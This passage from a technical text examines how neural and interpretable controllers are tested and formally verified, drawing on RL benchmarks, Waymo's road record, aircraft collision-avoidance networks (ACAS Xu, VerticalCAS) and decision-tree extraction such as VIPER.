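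Rewards are often a poor guide to the remaining faults of a well-trained controller. In Cart Pole, every run in which the pole stays up for 500 steps earns 500 points, however close the pole came to falling. Lin and colleagues therefore ignore rewards in their method, *priority random testing*. They assume that people can often tell from the task which starting states are hardest, and they keep the tests far apart to avoid near-duplicates.

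The method chooses each new starting state one variable at a time. Suppose a variable ranges from 0 to 1 and earlier tests used the values 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The value 1 is 0.3 from the nearest test, while 0.5, the middle of the widest gap, is only 0.2 from the nearest test, so the method tries 1 first and 0.5 next. It therefore favours range limits. The method begins with the variable that has the widest gap relative to its range. It then keeps only the earlier tests with similar values of that variable and looks for the widest gap among them in the remaining variables. A small random shift keeps the choices from being completely predictable.

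The hardest starting states can be in the middle of the range rather than at its limits. If so, the engineer can flip each half of the range so that tests meant for the ends land in the middle.

Lin and colleagues tried the method on four agents that seldom fail. They verified that the hardest starts could be solved. For three of the tasks they also supplied other agents to confirm that success was possible wherever the tested ones failed, so those failures were not hopeless starts. The last three columns give the mean number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions:

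| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Priority random testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

With only 20 repetitions, these means are noisy. Random testing should take 1/p tests on average to find a failure, where p is the probability that a test fails. For the humanoid, that is 100,000/112, or about 893 tests. Against that figure, priority random testing needs about 41% fewer tests, rather than 58% fewer. On the other three tasks, it needs at least 75% fewer by either measure. On the humanoid, whose starting state has 47 variables, its advantage over two of the other methods, the fuzzer CureFuzz and the search method QD, was not statistically significant.

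Mountain Car is the exception in the table. A car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 200 steps. This agent's failures clustered around a starting position of −0.3, in a range from −1 to 0. Lin and colleagues had flipped the ranges to favour the middle because the hardest start should be at rest near the bottom, at about −0.5, so many early tests sampled the wrong positions. MDPFuzz followed the low rewards surrounding the failures and reached them in only 96 tests on average.

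That count appears to leave out 2,000 random runs that MDPFuzz used as preparation. At a rate of 56 failures in 100,000, there is a 67% chance that those runs would include at least one failure. Even if we leave out the preparation, priority random testing reached its first failure sooner than MDPFuzz, in 2.2 seconds compared with 4.7, because it spends so little time choosing each test.

The failures of agents trained with different algorithms tended to cluster in the same hard regions, which supports choosing those regions based on the task. Isolated failures also occurred elsewhere, and only widely spread tests are likely to find them. Tests that are too concentrated can miss failures, as happened with G-Model, a method that trains a generative model to produce tests. In 19 of 20 attempts on Mountain Car, it ran 100,000 tests without finding a failure.

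The choice of variables matters because range limits are not necessarily boundary states. For the braking car, the extremes of speed and gap are mostly useless as tests. But an engineer could replace the gap with the margin d − v²/10 and set its lower limit to zero. That limit is the edge of the recoverable states, so the method would favour tests there.

Even 3,000 passes from priority random testing don't support the 95% bound, because the tests are not drawn independently from the conditions of use. The same applies to fuzzing, falsification and DreamTest. To estimate a failure rate as well as find faults, engineers need to run a separate set of random scenarios or weight the test results, as in importance sampling.

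### Waymo's record on the road

Driving on public roads directly samples the conditions a controller will face in use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely heavily on neural networks, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that also found a large reduction in crashes, over about 50 million miles.

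The calculation for passing tests also applies to crash records. In Los Angeles, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 67.1 million miles. Dividing 3 by that distance gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. Waymo also had none in the Atlanta area, but over only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers at the local rate would have about a 15% chance of covering that distance without such a crash, so Atlanta's record alone is weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

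The comparison also covers a limited range of conditions. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars in an earlier version of the data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped.

In November 2026, Waymo's cars failed in a situation that these figures hardly measure. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) also reports another incident, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

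The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to these zones. After the ban, Waymo suspended its freeway service nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

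The injury statistics could not have revealed this problem. Waymo says the November incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not be counted, and freeway construction closures probably account for a tiny share of the miles driven. Most of the 271 million miles also came before any changes Waymo made after the pause in May. Three cars made the same mistake at one closure, which suggests a fault tied to the situation, like the braking car's fault at 40.305 m. The fault may be in how the cars recognise a closure rather than in how they choose an action, but a low average crash rate doesn't rule it out in either case.

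ABC News reports that Waymo must show its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations before it can resume freeway driving in California. Ordinary driving would produce that evidence slowly, because the cars seldom encounter those situations.

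## What happened when one aircraft policy was checked as a table and as neural networks?

Aircraft rarely come dangerously close to each other, so ordinary flying provides little evidence about the decisions that matter most. After a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration developed TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft threatens theirs. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a policy computed as a very large table. Researchers have trained neural networks to imitate such tables, and both the tables and the networks have since been formally checked.

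The system is designed to prevent *near mid-air collisions*, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The aircraft carrying the system is the *ownship*, and the other is the *intruder*. The forbidden zone around the ownship is shaped like a hockey puck.

The policies that researchers checked are close relatives, but they are not identical:

| Policy | Advice | What researchers checked |
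|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, run 13 | Climb or descend | A table from a development version for large aircraft |
| ACAS Xu, early prototype | Turn left or right | 45 networks for unmanned aircraft |
| ACAS Xu | Turn left or right | A table, and five of the 45 networks |
| VerticalCAS | Climb or descend | Two different sets of nine networks |

VerticalCAS is a simplified, open-source research policy loosely based on an early prototype of the airliner version. No aircraft uses it. A fault in one of these policies does not necessarily exist in the others.

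### How engineers compute the table

The table comes from a Markov decision process. A state describes the encounter, including the aircraft's relative position, their speeds and the previous advisory. A near collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one, because pilots would stop trusting a system that interrupted them too often. A computer then works out a score for every advisory a in every state s on a grid:

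Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, and the sum is the expected score from the next state onwards if the system makes the best choices. In flight, the system looks up each advisory's score for the current state and gives the advisory with the highest score.

Suppose the scoring deducts 1,000 points for a near collision and 1 for an alert. The system then alerts the pilot only if doing so now, rather than a second later, lowers the risk of a near collision by more than 1 in 1,000. If nothing can prevent the near collision, an alert loses a point and gains nothing, so the best-scoring advisory is, oddly, "clear of conflict", which means that no action is necessary. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) saw this in VerticalCAS, as they report in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations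 of Safe Regions*. When less than six seconds remained before the encounter, they made the system use the advice it would give at six seconds.

### Why networks replaced the table

The ACAS Xu table for turns has seven state variables and 120 million grid points. It stores a score for each of five advisories at every point, which makes 600 million numbers, or over 2 GB, even after engineers thinned the original table by a factor of 180. Modern hardware can easily hold this, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimated that a version for existing equipment should use less than 120 MB.

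Decision trees were tried first, but trees of up to 100 MB still chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of states. A neural network needed only 2.4 MB and did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency in simulated encounters, probably because it smoothed out the jumps between grid points.

The network could predict scores accurately and still choose a different advisory from the table, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two advisories with nearly equal scores. When the table advised a turn, a network trained with an ordinary objective gave the same advisory only 72% to 74% of the time. Larger training penalties for errors that could change the order raised this to between 90% and 94%.

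### Proved safe regions

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out where each vertical advisory is safe without using the table at all. Suppose the ownship is flying level and the system advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The pilot has to accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, so the ownship reaches that rate in about three seconds. After t seconds it has gained at least

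25t − 39 feet

If the two aircraft will be within 500 ft of each other horizontally in 20 seconds, the ownship will have climbed at least 461 ft by then. An intruder in level flight is safe if it starts less than 361 ft above the ownship, because the ownship will end up more than 100 ft above it. With five seconds left, the ownship gains 86 ft, which isn't enough to get 100 ft above even an intruder that starts at the same altitude.

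Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues proved such regions correct with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proofs hold for every speed and position, not just those on a grid, as long as the intruder's vertical speed and the aircraft's relative horizontal velocity stay constant.

The researchers defined these first regions by assuming that the pilot will follow each advisory forever. A real system can change its advisory, so they also defined *safeable* advisories, which a stronger or opposite advisory can still correct later. Giving an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists is much like choosing the wrong action in a boundary state. The match isn't exact, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary for safety, so some advisories that fail them are harmless.

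### Where the table disagreed

Jeannin and colleagues compared these regions with the table at all 648 billion combinations of grid values, for 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a disagreement only if another advisory would have passed, which excluded states where it was already too late.

Among the 196 billion states with no previous alert, about 15 billion disagreed with the first, stricter regions. Many of these disagreements were deliberate, since the system often waits or gives a mild advisory before a stronger one. Far fewer states broke the safeable condition, between 32 million and 899 million out of 648 billion. The lowest and highest counts used the same pilot reaction time but differed in how much the pilot might accelerate up or down before complying, so the number of "errors" in the table depends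 heavily on the model of the pilot.

In one disagreement, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 ft/min towards an intruder that is 600 ft above it and descending at 1,500 ft/min. If both continue, they cross altitudes about ten seconds later, while still roughly 1,900 ft apart horizontally. But the table advises "do not climb". A pilot who obeys gains only about 68 ft more before levelling off, and the intruder descends into the forbidden zone. A later advisory might still prevent this. The ACAS X team had already found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

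In another example, the table's advisory breaks the safeable condition. Both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 ft above the ownship and descending faster, at 3,000 ft/min. The table's advisory is for the ownship to maintain its descent. Even the strongest descent advisory requires only 2,500 ft/min, so the intruder keeps closing in from above, and a reversal would come too late under the assumed pilot delays. An immediate advisory to climb would have avoided the near collision.

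This comparison covered every grid point of the table, but Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification. ACAS X interpolates between grid points, and they proved nothing about the states in between. Even if the system selects the same advisory throughout a grid cell, the curved edge of that advisory's safe region may pass through the cell. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and left out parts of the system outside the core tables.

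### What Reluplex proved about the networks

For faster lookup, researchers replaced the single ACAS Xu network with 45 smaller ones, each for one previous advisory and one value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons, and together they need less than 3 MB. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but even that many independent passes would only rule out failure rates above about 2 in a million. *Reluplex* (2017) therefore checked ten one-step properties with the solver it introduced:

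| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores very badly | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
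| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
| Four other properties | 1 each | All proved | 5 to 50 hours each |

The 35 counterexamples in the second row were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The one in the sixth row was a copying error, since the network disagreed with the table there. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The 2026 verifiers described earlier usually finish such checks in seconds.

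The property in the third row mostly doesn't check boundary states, although it sounds as if it does. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away and the aircraft approach each other at over 1,900 ft/s, so they are within 500 ft in at most 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn of 3° per second moves the ownship sideways by just over 10 ft. A turn therefore can't prevent a near collision if the aircraft are already at similar altitudes, and it isn't needed if they won't be for another five seconds, because they will have passed each other by then. The fourth row is more informative because the aircraft close at only 200 to 500 ft/s, so a turn can sometimes still help.

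### Following whole encounters

One-step properties like these don't show whether a series of advisories keeps the aircraft apart. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) followed sets of states through whole encounters and verified networks for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, a similar policy for turns. It then widened the range of accelerations and turn rates allowed for the aircraft until the proof failed, which shows how closely the aircraft have to follow the advice.

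The prototype ACAS Xu networks did worse. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) worked backwards from collisions, using states rounded to a grid, and found encounters that the networks fail to resolve. In one, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the networks keep advising a weak right turn while the distance shrinks to about 2,500 ft. They advise a strong right turn only at 2,306 ft, seven seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

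### Safeable regions and exact switching points

Julian and colleagues (2019) checked nine VerticalCAS networks, each with six layers of 45 neurons, against the safeable regions. They cut the regions into 42,032 straight-edged pieces that Reluplex can handle and searched each piece for an unsafeable advisory where a safeable one existed. After 11 hours, Reluplex had found counterexamples in 3,957 pieces, about 9%. In 2,605 of those, roughly two-thirds, the advisory was "clear of conflict", which means the network gave no alert where one was needed.

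Many of the others occurred where a network switches between two advisories. For an intruder approaching at nearly the same altitude, the region where "climb" is safeable and the region where "descend" is safeable can meet at a single point. The network passes the check only if its switching surface goes exactly through that point, which is unlikely for any approximation. The researchers consider this requirement too strict and suggest checking only the states where at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network some room to switch. But that would leave out the boundary states where only one advisory is safeable, and a mistake is most serious there.

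A network can also be designed so that it always satisfies the safeable property. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) describes such networks, which gave no unsafeable advisories in the paper's experiments.

### Checking a network against a proved envelope

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) turned this kind of comparison into a general method in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The method starts from a *control envelope*, which lists the permitted actions in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the envelope stays safe forever. A network verifier then checks a one-step property derived from the envelope, namely that the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the proved invariant set. If the verifier proves this, the closed loop is safe for an unlimited time.

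Their introductory example is almost the same as the braking car. The car must keep a gap of at least v²/(2B) to the car in front, where v is its speed relative to that car and B is its maximum braking rate. One network with good training results chose an unsafe action for about 3% of inputs. The researchers retrained it twice, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions, and then proved it safe except at very small gaps, where a backup controller could brake instead. The proof took 124 seconds. They also tested four closed-loop tools on 0.009% of the same states. Only one succeeded, and it took 711 seconds to prove the car safe for a tenth of a second.

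The aircraft envelope comes from Jeannin and colleagues. Its conditions are nonlinear, and most network verifiers accept only linear ones. The method therefore uses a linear approximation, runs an ordinary verifier, and checks each apparent violation against the exact conditions. One of the proofs needed this last check because the approximation alone had produced false alarms.

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to VerticalCAS networks with six layers of 45 neurons, for intruders in level flight. The method proved that the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, taking about 20 minutes for each. The other six networks they checked were unsafe. Finding the first counterexample took between two and 83 minutes, and listing all the unsafe regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network. In one case, after telling the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the system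 tells them to descend at 1,500 ft/min or more, and a near collision follows six seconds later.

The lists contain from 5,259 to 49,428 regions per network, but these counts don't measure how much of the state space is unsafe. Each region is part of one linear piece of the network, so a single fault can cover many of them. The two proofs ignore "clear of conflict" advisories, which made up most of the failures in the 2019 check. They also assume that the intruder doesn't climb or descend, and when the researchers dropped this assumption, they found counterexamples for both "safe" networks.

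### VerticalCAS in the 2026 competition

The annual closed-loop competition uses a smaller version of VerticalCAS, with nine networks that each have five layers of 20 neurons. The intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The aircraft are 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, and the vertical distance between them has to stay above 100 ft for ten seconds.

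The original benchmark lets the pilot respond to each advisory with any of several accelerations. To simplify it, the tools assumed either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. These are the results that Sasaki and colleagues report for CORA:

| Initial climb rate | Middle response | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 ft/s | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 ft/s | Verified | Violated |
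| −25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| −28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

CROWN-Reach gave the same eight verdicts. The JuliaReach results cover only the middle response and match on all four cases, and there are no reported immrax results for this benchmark. No tool took more than 0.4 seconds on any case. The agreement makes a software error unlikely. However, the "worst" response may not be the worst over a whole run, because a different acceleration at one step can change the next advisory.

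We can learn little about the networks from these violations, because no advisory could have met the requirement at −28.5 ft/s. Even if the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at a third of gravity, the strongest response in the benchmark, the vertical distance is at most 97.5 ft after two seconds. The same is true at −25.5 ft/s for the closest starting positions. These are bad states by the benchmark's definition of safety. The violations also aren't near collisions, since the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the test ends.

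The most informative row is −22.5 ft/s, where the outcome depends on how the pilot responds. If the pilot starts climbing at once with the middle response, the aircraft stay at least 102 ft apart vertically. If the pilot starts from the closest position and gives the weakest permitted response to an ordinary climb advisory, the distance falls to just under 98 ft unless the system strengthens its advice after the first second. That change would keep the aircraft more than 100 ft apart, so this violation could be due to the policy.

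### Errors in the policy and errors in the copy

A network that imitates a table can fail because the table was wrong or because the network copied it inaccurately. The "do not climb" advisory in run 13 was a fault in the policy, so a perfect copy would have repeated it. The counterexample after "weak left" in ACAS Xu was a copying error. For VerticalCAS, checking the networks alone can't distinguish between the two causes. Running the same checks on the table they learned from would show which faults came from the table.

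Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, measured copying errors by comparing five of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with the tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of states where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where its advisory is a turn. An average over all states would obscure this difference, because "clear of conflict" covers most of the table.

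These figures are much worse than the 90% to 94% for turns in the 2018 study. Some of the difference may come from the tables rather than the networks. The 2026 tables have about 449 million grid points, compared with 120 million in 2018, so the networks may have learned from a different version. A network that chooses a different turn from the table may also still avoid the intruder, for example with a weak left instead of a strong left.

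Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the table, without approximation, into a binary decision diagram. This resembles a decision tree that asks yes-or-no questions, except that identical branches are stored only once. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many branches are identical. The order of the questions also affects the diagram's size. For one of the five tables, a better order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. To check a property, a program combines the diagram with a description of the forbidden decisions and tests whether any state satisfies both. The answer is exact for every grid point. Because ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point instead of interpolating, the answer also covers the states between grid points, as long as the property treats each grid cell as a unit.

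Nobody could read all of a diagram with half a million nodes or a table with hundreds of millions of entries. Finding the faulty advisories in run 13 required a computer search. The diagrams also keep only the winning advisory and discard the scores. Julian and colleagues (2018) explain that ACAS Xu uses the scores to average over uncertain sensor readings and to combine advice about several intruders, so a system that needs to do either would have to store more than the diagrams contain.

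## Are interpretable controllers easier to verify?

A decision tree's individual decisions are much easier to check than a neural network's, but in a closed loop the tree loses this advantage in the worst case. Real controllers may be much easier to verify than the worst case, so researchers have also timed verifiers on both kinds. Verification is usually faster for the interpretable controllers. But the two controllers in a comparison rarely behave the same, and several comparisons used verifiers that newer tools now outperform.

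### How VIPER extracts a tree

The best-known comparison comes from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced the VIPER algorithm in 2018. Good decision trees were hard to train by reinforcement learning, so VIPER fits a tree to the decisions of a trained neural network, the *teacher*.

The obvious way to do this is to record what the teacher does and fit a tree to the recording. But after a small mistake, the tree may reach states that the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

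1. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the teacher, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label each state with the teacher's action and add it to a growing set of examples.
3. Draw a training set from the examples, picking critical states more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. Most of this procedure comes from an older algorithm called DAgger. VIPER adds the extra weight on critical states:

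weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total reward that follows if the system takes action a and the teacher then takes over, and V(s) is the total if the teacher also chooses the first action. The weight is therefore the most reward the system can lose by taking one wrong action. Pranger and colleagues rank states for testing in nearly the same way, but they assume that the best possible policy, rather than the teacher, takes over. As in their ranking, the braking car's boundary states would get a high weight, and its bad states would get no weight.

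Bastani and colleagues give an example of why agreeing with the teacher in most states isn't enough. In a simplified version, a corridor has a door near its left end, with the largest prize behind the door and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher walks left and goes through the door. A copy that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the door, but it walks past the door and gets nothing. A copy that always walks right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere and still gets the smaller prize. The first copy scores better if the training objective only counts disagreements, but the second scores better with VIPER's weights.

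If one mistake can forfeit all later reward, DAgger's guarantee allows a loss that grows with the square of the run's length. With the weights, the loss grows only in proportion to the length, provided the copy is accurate in critical states. The proof doesn't strictly cover decision trees, because the fitting step breaks one of its assumptions. In the video game Pong, though, the weights made the trees much smaller:

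| Score reached (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

### The first timings

Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Pong's states change, so they could not prove that the 769-node tree always wins. They instead measured its *robustness*, which is how far the inputs can move from a given state before the tree chooses a different action. They did this at five random states, and each measurement took just under 2.9 seconds.

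For comparison, Reluplex was used to measure the robustness of a separate neural network trained on the same inputs. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Measuring the tree's robustness was about 4 to 220 times faster on the states where Reluplex finished, and the results were precise to within 0.00001 rather than 0.1.

This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. Reluplex needed hours for many checks on the aircraft networks, but the 2026 verifiers usually complete such checks in seconds. A small Pong network with few inputs would probably take no longer.

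Verifying the tree could also take less time. Bastani and colleagues solved an optimization problem for every leaf, but a leaf of an axis-aligned tree is a box, and computing the distance to a box takes only a few comparisons. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, show that the whole check takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. (Their printed formula uses the smallest distance over the inputs, which looks like a mistake. Every input has to be within its range to enter a box, so the formula should use the largest distance.) For a tree with 385 leaves and seven inputs, the check needs about 5,400 comparisons, which take far less than a millisecond.

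The tree is still faster to verify, but for an engineer the difference between a millisecond and a few seconds matters much less than the difference between three seconds and a timeout. Robustness is also a weak substitute for safety. A robust policy can still choose the wrong action, and any safe policy has to switch actions somewhere, so it can't be robust at every state.

### A perfect score and a losing tree

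Bastani and colleagues wrote the rules for a toy version of Pong themselves, so they could attempt a proof. The ball bounces off the top and sides without losing speed, and the player has to keep it from passing the paddle at the bottom. VIPER extracted a decision tree with only 31 nodes from a neural network. Over 50 games, both the tree and the network reached the maximum score of 250.

The property to be verified was that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. Since the property applies again after each return, proving it would cover a game of any length. But the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it.

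Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found two ways to remove it: adding a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action in the faulty region, or lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The second fix shows that engineers can sometimes change the system instead of the controller.

Bastani and colleagues report that the original network didn't have this fault, but that they couldn't tell whether it had others. So the extraction introduced an error, and the proof for the repaired tree doesn't apply to the network. This is a serious problem if engineers keep the network and treat the tree as an explanation of it, but not if they deploy the tree itself.

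A tree can also reproduce the faults of the controller it was extracted from. On the cart-pole task, the network and the extracted tree both kept the pole up in every test, but neither was *stable*, meaning the system did not settle at its balance point. Bastani and colleagues then extracted a three-node tree, with linear formulas instead of fixed actions in its leaves, from a classical controller designed for stability. They proved this tree stable near the balance point in 3.9 seconds. The proof concerns only the leaf that contains the balance point, so in effect they verified one linear formula.

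### One policy in two forms

Chang and colleagues convert the network into a tree exactly, which avoids the gap between teacher and copy. The tree's tests first check whether neurons are active, one at a time. For the braking car's small network, the first test could be whether v − d/4 is positive, which determines whether neuron A is active. Once the state of every neuron on a path is known, the remaining tests compare the actions' scores. The algorithm skips any test whose answer follows from earlier ones, and it converted every network in the study in less than a minute.

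A proof about the tree's behavior also holds for the network because the two always choose the same action. Engineers can verify the tree and run the network, which computes actions faster.

Chang and colleagues then verified the tree and the network with the same solver, which they had built from two existing ones. When the solver followed the reachable states step by step, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster for Mountain Car, the task of driving out of a valley, and up to twice as fast for the cart-pole. When the solver treated a whole run as a single problem, it could verify only short runs of either form. For Mountain Car, it exceeded the limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) on runs longer than 38 steps with a network of one hidden neuron, and on runs longer than 64 steps with the corresponding three-leaf tree. For the cart-pole, it failed beyond ten steps with both forms.

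The trees probably speed up verification because they list the combinations of active neurons that can occur, so the solver doesn't have to work them out again at every step. Readability can't explain the speed-up, since most tests in these trees combine several inputs and the policy is exactly as complicated as before. Modern network verifiers also split on neurons and discard impossible combinations, which may give them much of the same benefit. Chang and colleagues left the comparison with leading verifiers to future work.

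### Networks designed for verification

In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) change the network's design before training instead of simplifying a finished network. Their network first determines which box of a grid contains the state, then outputs the coefficients of a linear formula that gives the action. The coefficients are the same throughout a box, so after training, engineers can extract one formula per box and give the verifier only those formulas.

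The size of the network then hardly affects verification time. On one benchmark, verification took about 2.3 seconds both for a network with two layers of 20 neurons and for one with three layers of 100. For ordinary networks of those sizes, the tool Polar took 17 and 125 seconds.

Tian and colleagues tested 26 combinations of task and network, training every controller to the same reward threshold. They verified all 26 of their own networks. The tool Polar verified 20 of the ordinary networks, and another tool, Verisig 2.0, verified nine of the 14 it could handle. Verifying their networks was 1.4 to 55 times faster than using Polar on the ordinary ones, and up to 438 times faster than using Verisig. Their networks took 6% to 30% longer to train on the four tasks for which the paper gives training times.

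The most impressive result was on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Polar and Verisig ran out of time after two steps, while the new design reached 15 steps in 1,054 seconds. But this task needed only one box, so the verified controller is just one linear formula for each of its three outputs. That is about the easiest kind of controller to verify, and the result mainly shows that the task didn't need a neural network. On tasks that need many boxes, the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables.

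Tools for ordinary networks have also improved. In the 2026 competition, CORA followed a neural quadrotor controller through 50 decisions in 33 seconds. The times aren't directly comparable because the controllers and starting sets differ, but such a task can now be feasible with an ordinary network.

### Networks of logical formulas

The most thorough recent comparison is *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026). Its policies turn the state into yes-or-no facts, combine these with "and" or "or" into short formulas, and score each action by a weighted sum of the formulas that hold. Putrich and colleagues trained them to imitate neural teachers on 26 planning problems, such as driving a truck along an icy road and a logistics task at Airbus. Most of the problems have more than 100 million states.

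Some of the formula policies learned only which action the teacher chose, and others learned its score for every action. Putrich and colleagues also varied the facts available to the formulas. The plain version has a separate fact for each value of each variable. The other version uses conditions from the description of the task, such as "y is at most 5" or "x equals y + 1". Each verification could run for 24 hours:

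| Policy | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Timed out | Runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% |
| Learned choices, plain facts | 0 | 7 | 19 | 81% |
| Learned choices, task conditions | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% |
| Learned scores, plain facts | 2 | 3 | 21 | 52% |
| Learned scores, task conditions | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% |

In the two best cases, verification time fell from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds to 43. Both formula policies were safe, so the speed-up didn't come from finding a counterexample early.

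But the table shows that the verifier proved four teachers safe and at most four policies of any other kind. The additional verdicts were mostly "unsafe", and random runs had already found unsafe behavior in 18 of the 21 teachers whose verification timed out. The policies that learned scores also reached the goal much less often than their teachers. When Putrich and colleagues picked the best formula policy for each problem, putting safety first, the goal rate rose to 82%, but the number proved safe stayed at four.

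Policies written as logical formulas became much easier to verify only with task conditions, which cut the average formula from 65 facts to 8. With plain facts, the policies that learned scores timed out as often as the neural networks. The verifier used the general-purpose solver Z3 for the logical policies and a specialised solver for the neural networks, so some of the difference could come from the solvers.

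*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) argues that single trees may be too weak for realistic problems and verifies ensembles instead. It also notes that no established benchmark at the time compared different kinds of model on both accuracy and ease of verification. The dedicated tool's large lead in Jain and colleagues' tests suggests that, for ensembles, the choice of verifier can matter as much as the choice of model.

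### What an interpretable policy costs

A tree can match a network's performance if it grows large enough, but it may then be too large to read. To control half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER needed a tree with 9,757 nodes, which still earned 4% less reward than its teacher (4,014 compared with 4,189). A computer can check such a tree leaf by leaf, but a person can't read it in full. The same is true of the climate-control tree for Tucson, which is much smaller.

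Small trees with one fixed action per leaf often lose more. Paleja and colleagues compared trees of at most 32 leaves with neural networks of three sizes. These are the average rewards on four of their tasks:

| Policy | Pendulum | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping | Multi-lane traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that imitates a network | 777 | 185 | 395 | 1,249 |
| Tree trained directly, fixed actions | 984 | 192 | 374 | 1,272 |
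| Same, with two-input formulas in the leaves | 1,000 | 258 | 459 | 1,280 |
| Same, with all inputs in the formulas | 1,000 | 301 | 477 | 1,249 |
| Best of three neural networks | 1,000 | 299 | 478 | 1,240 |

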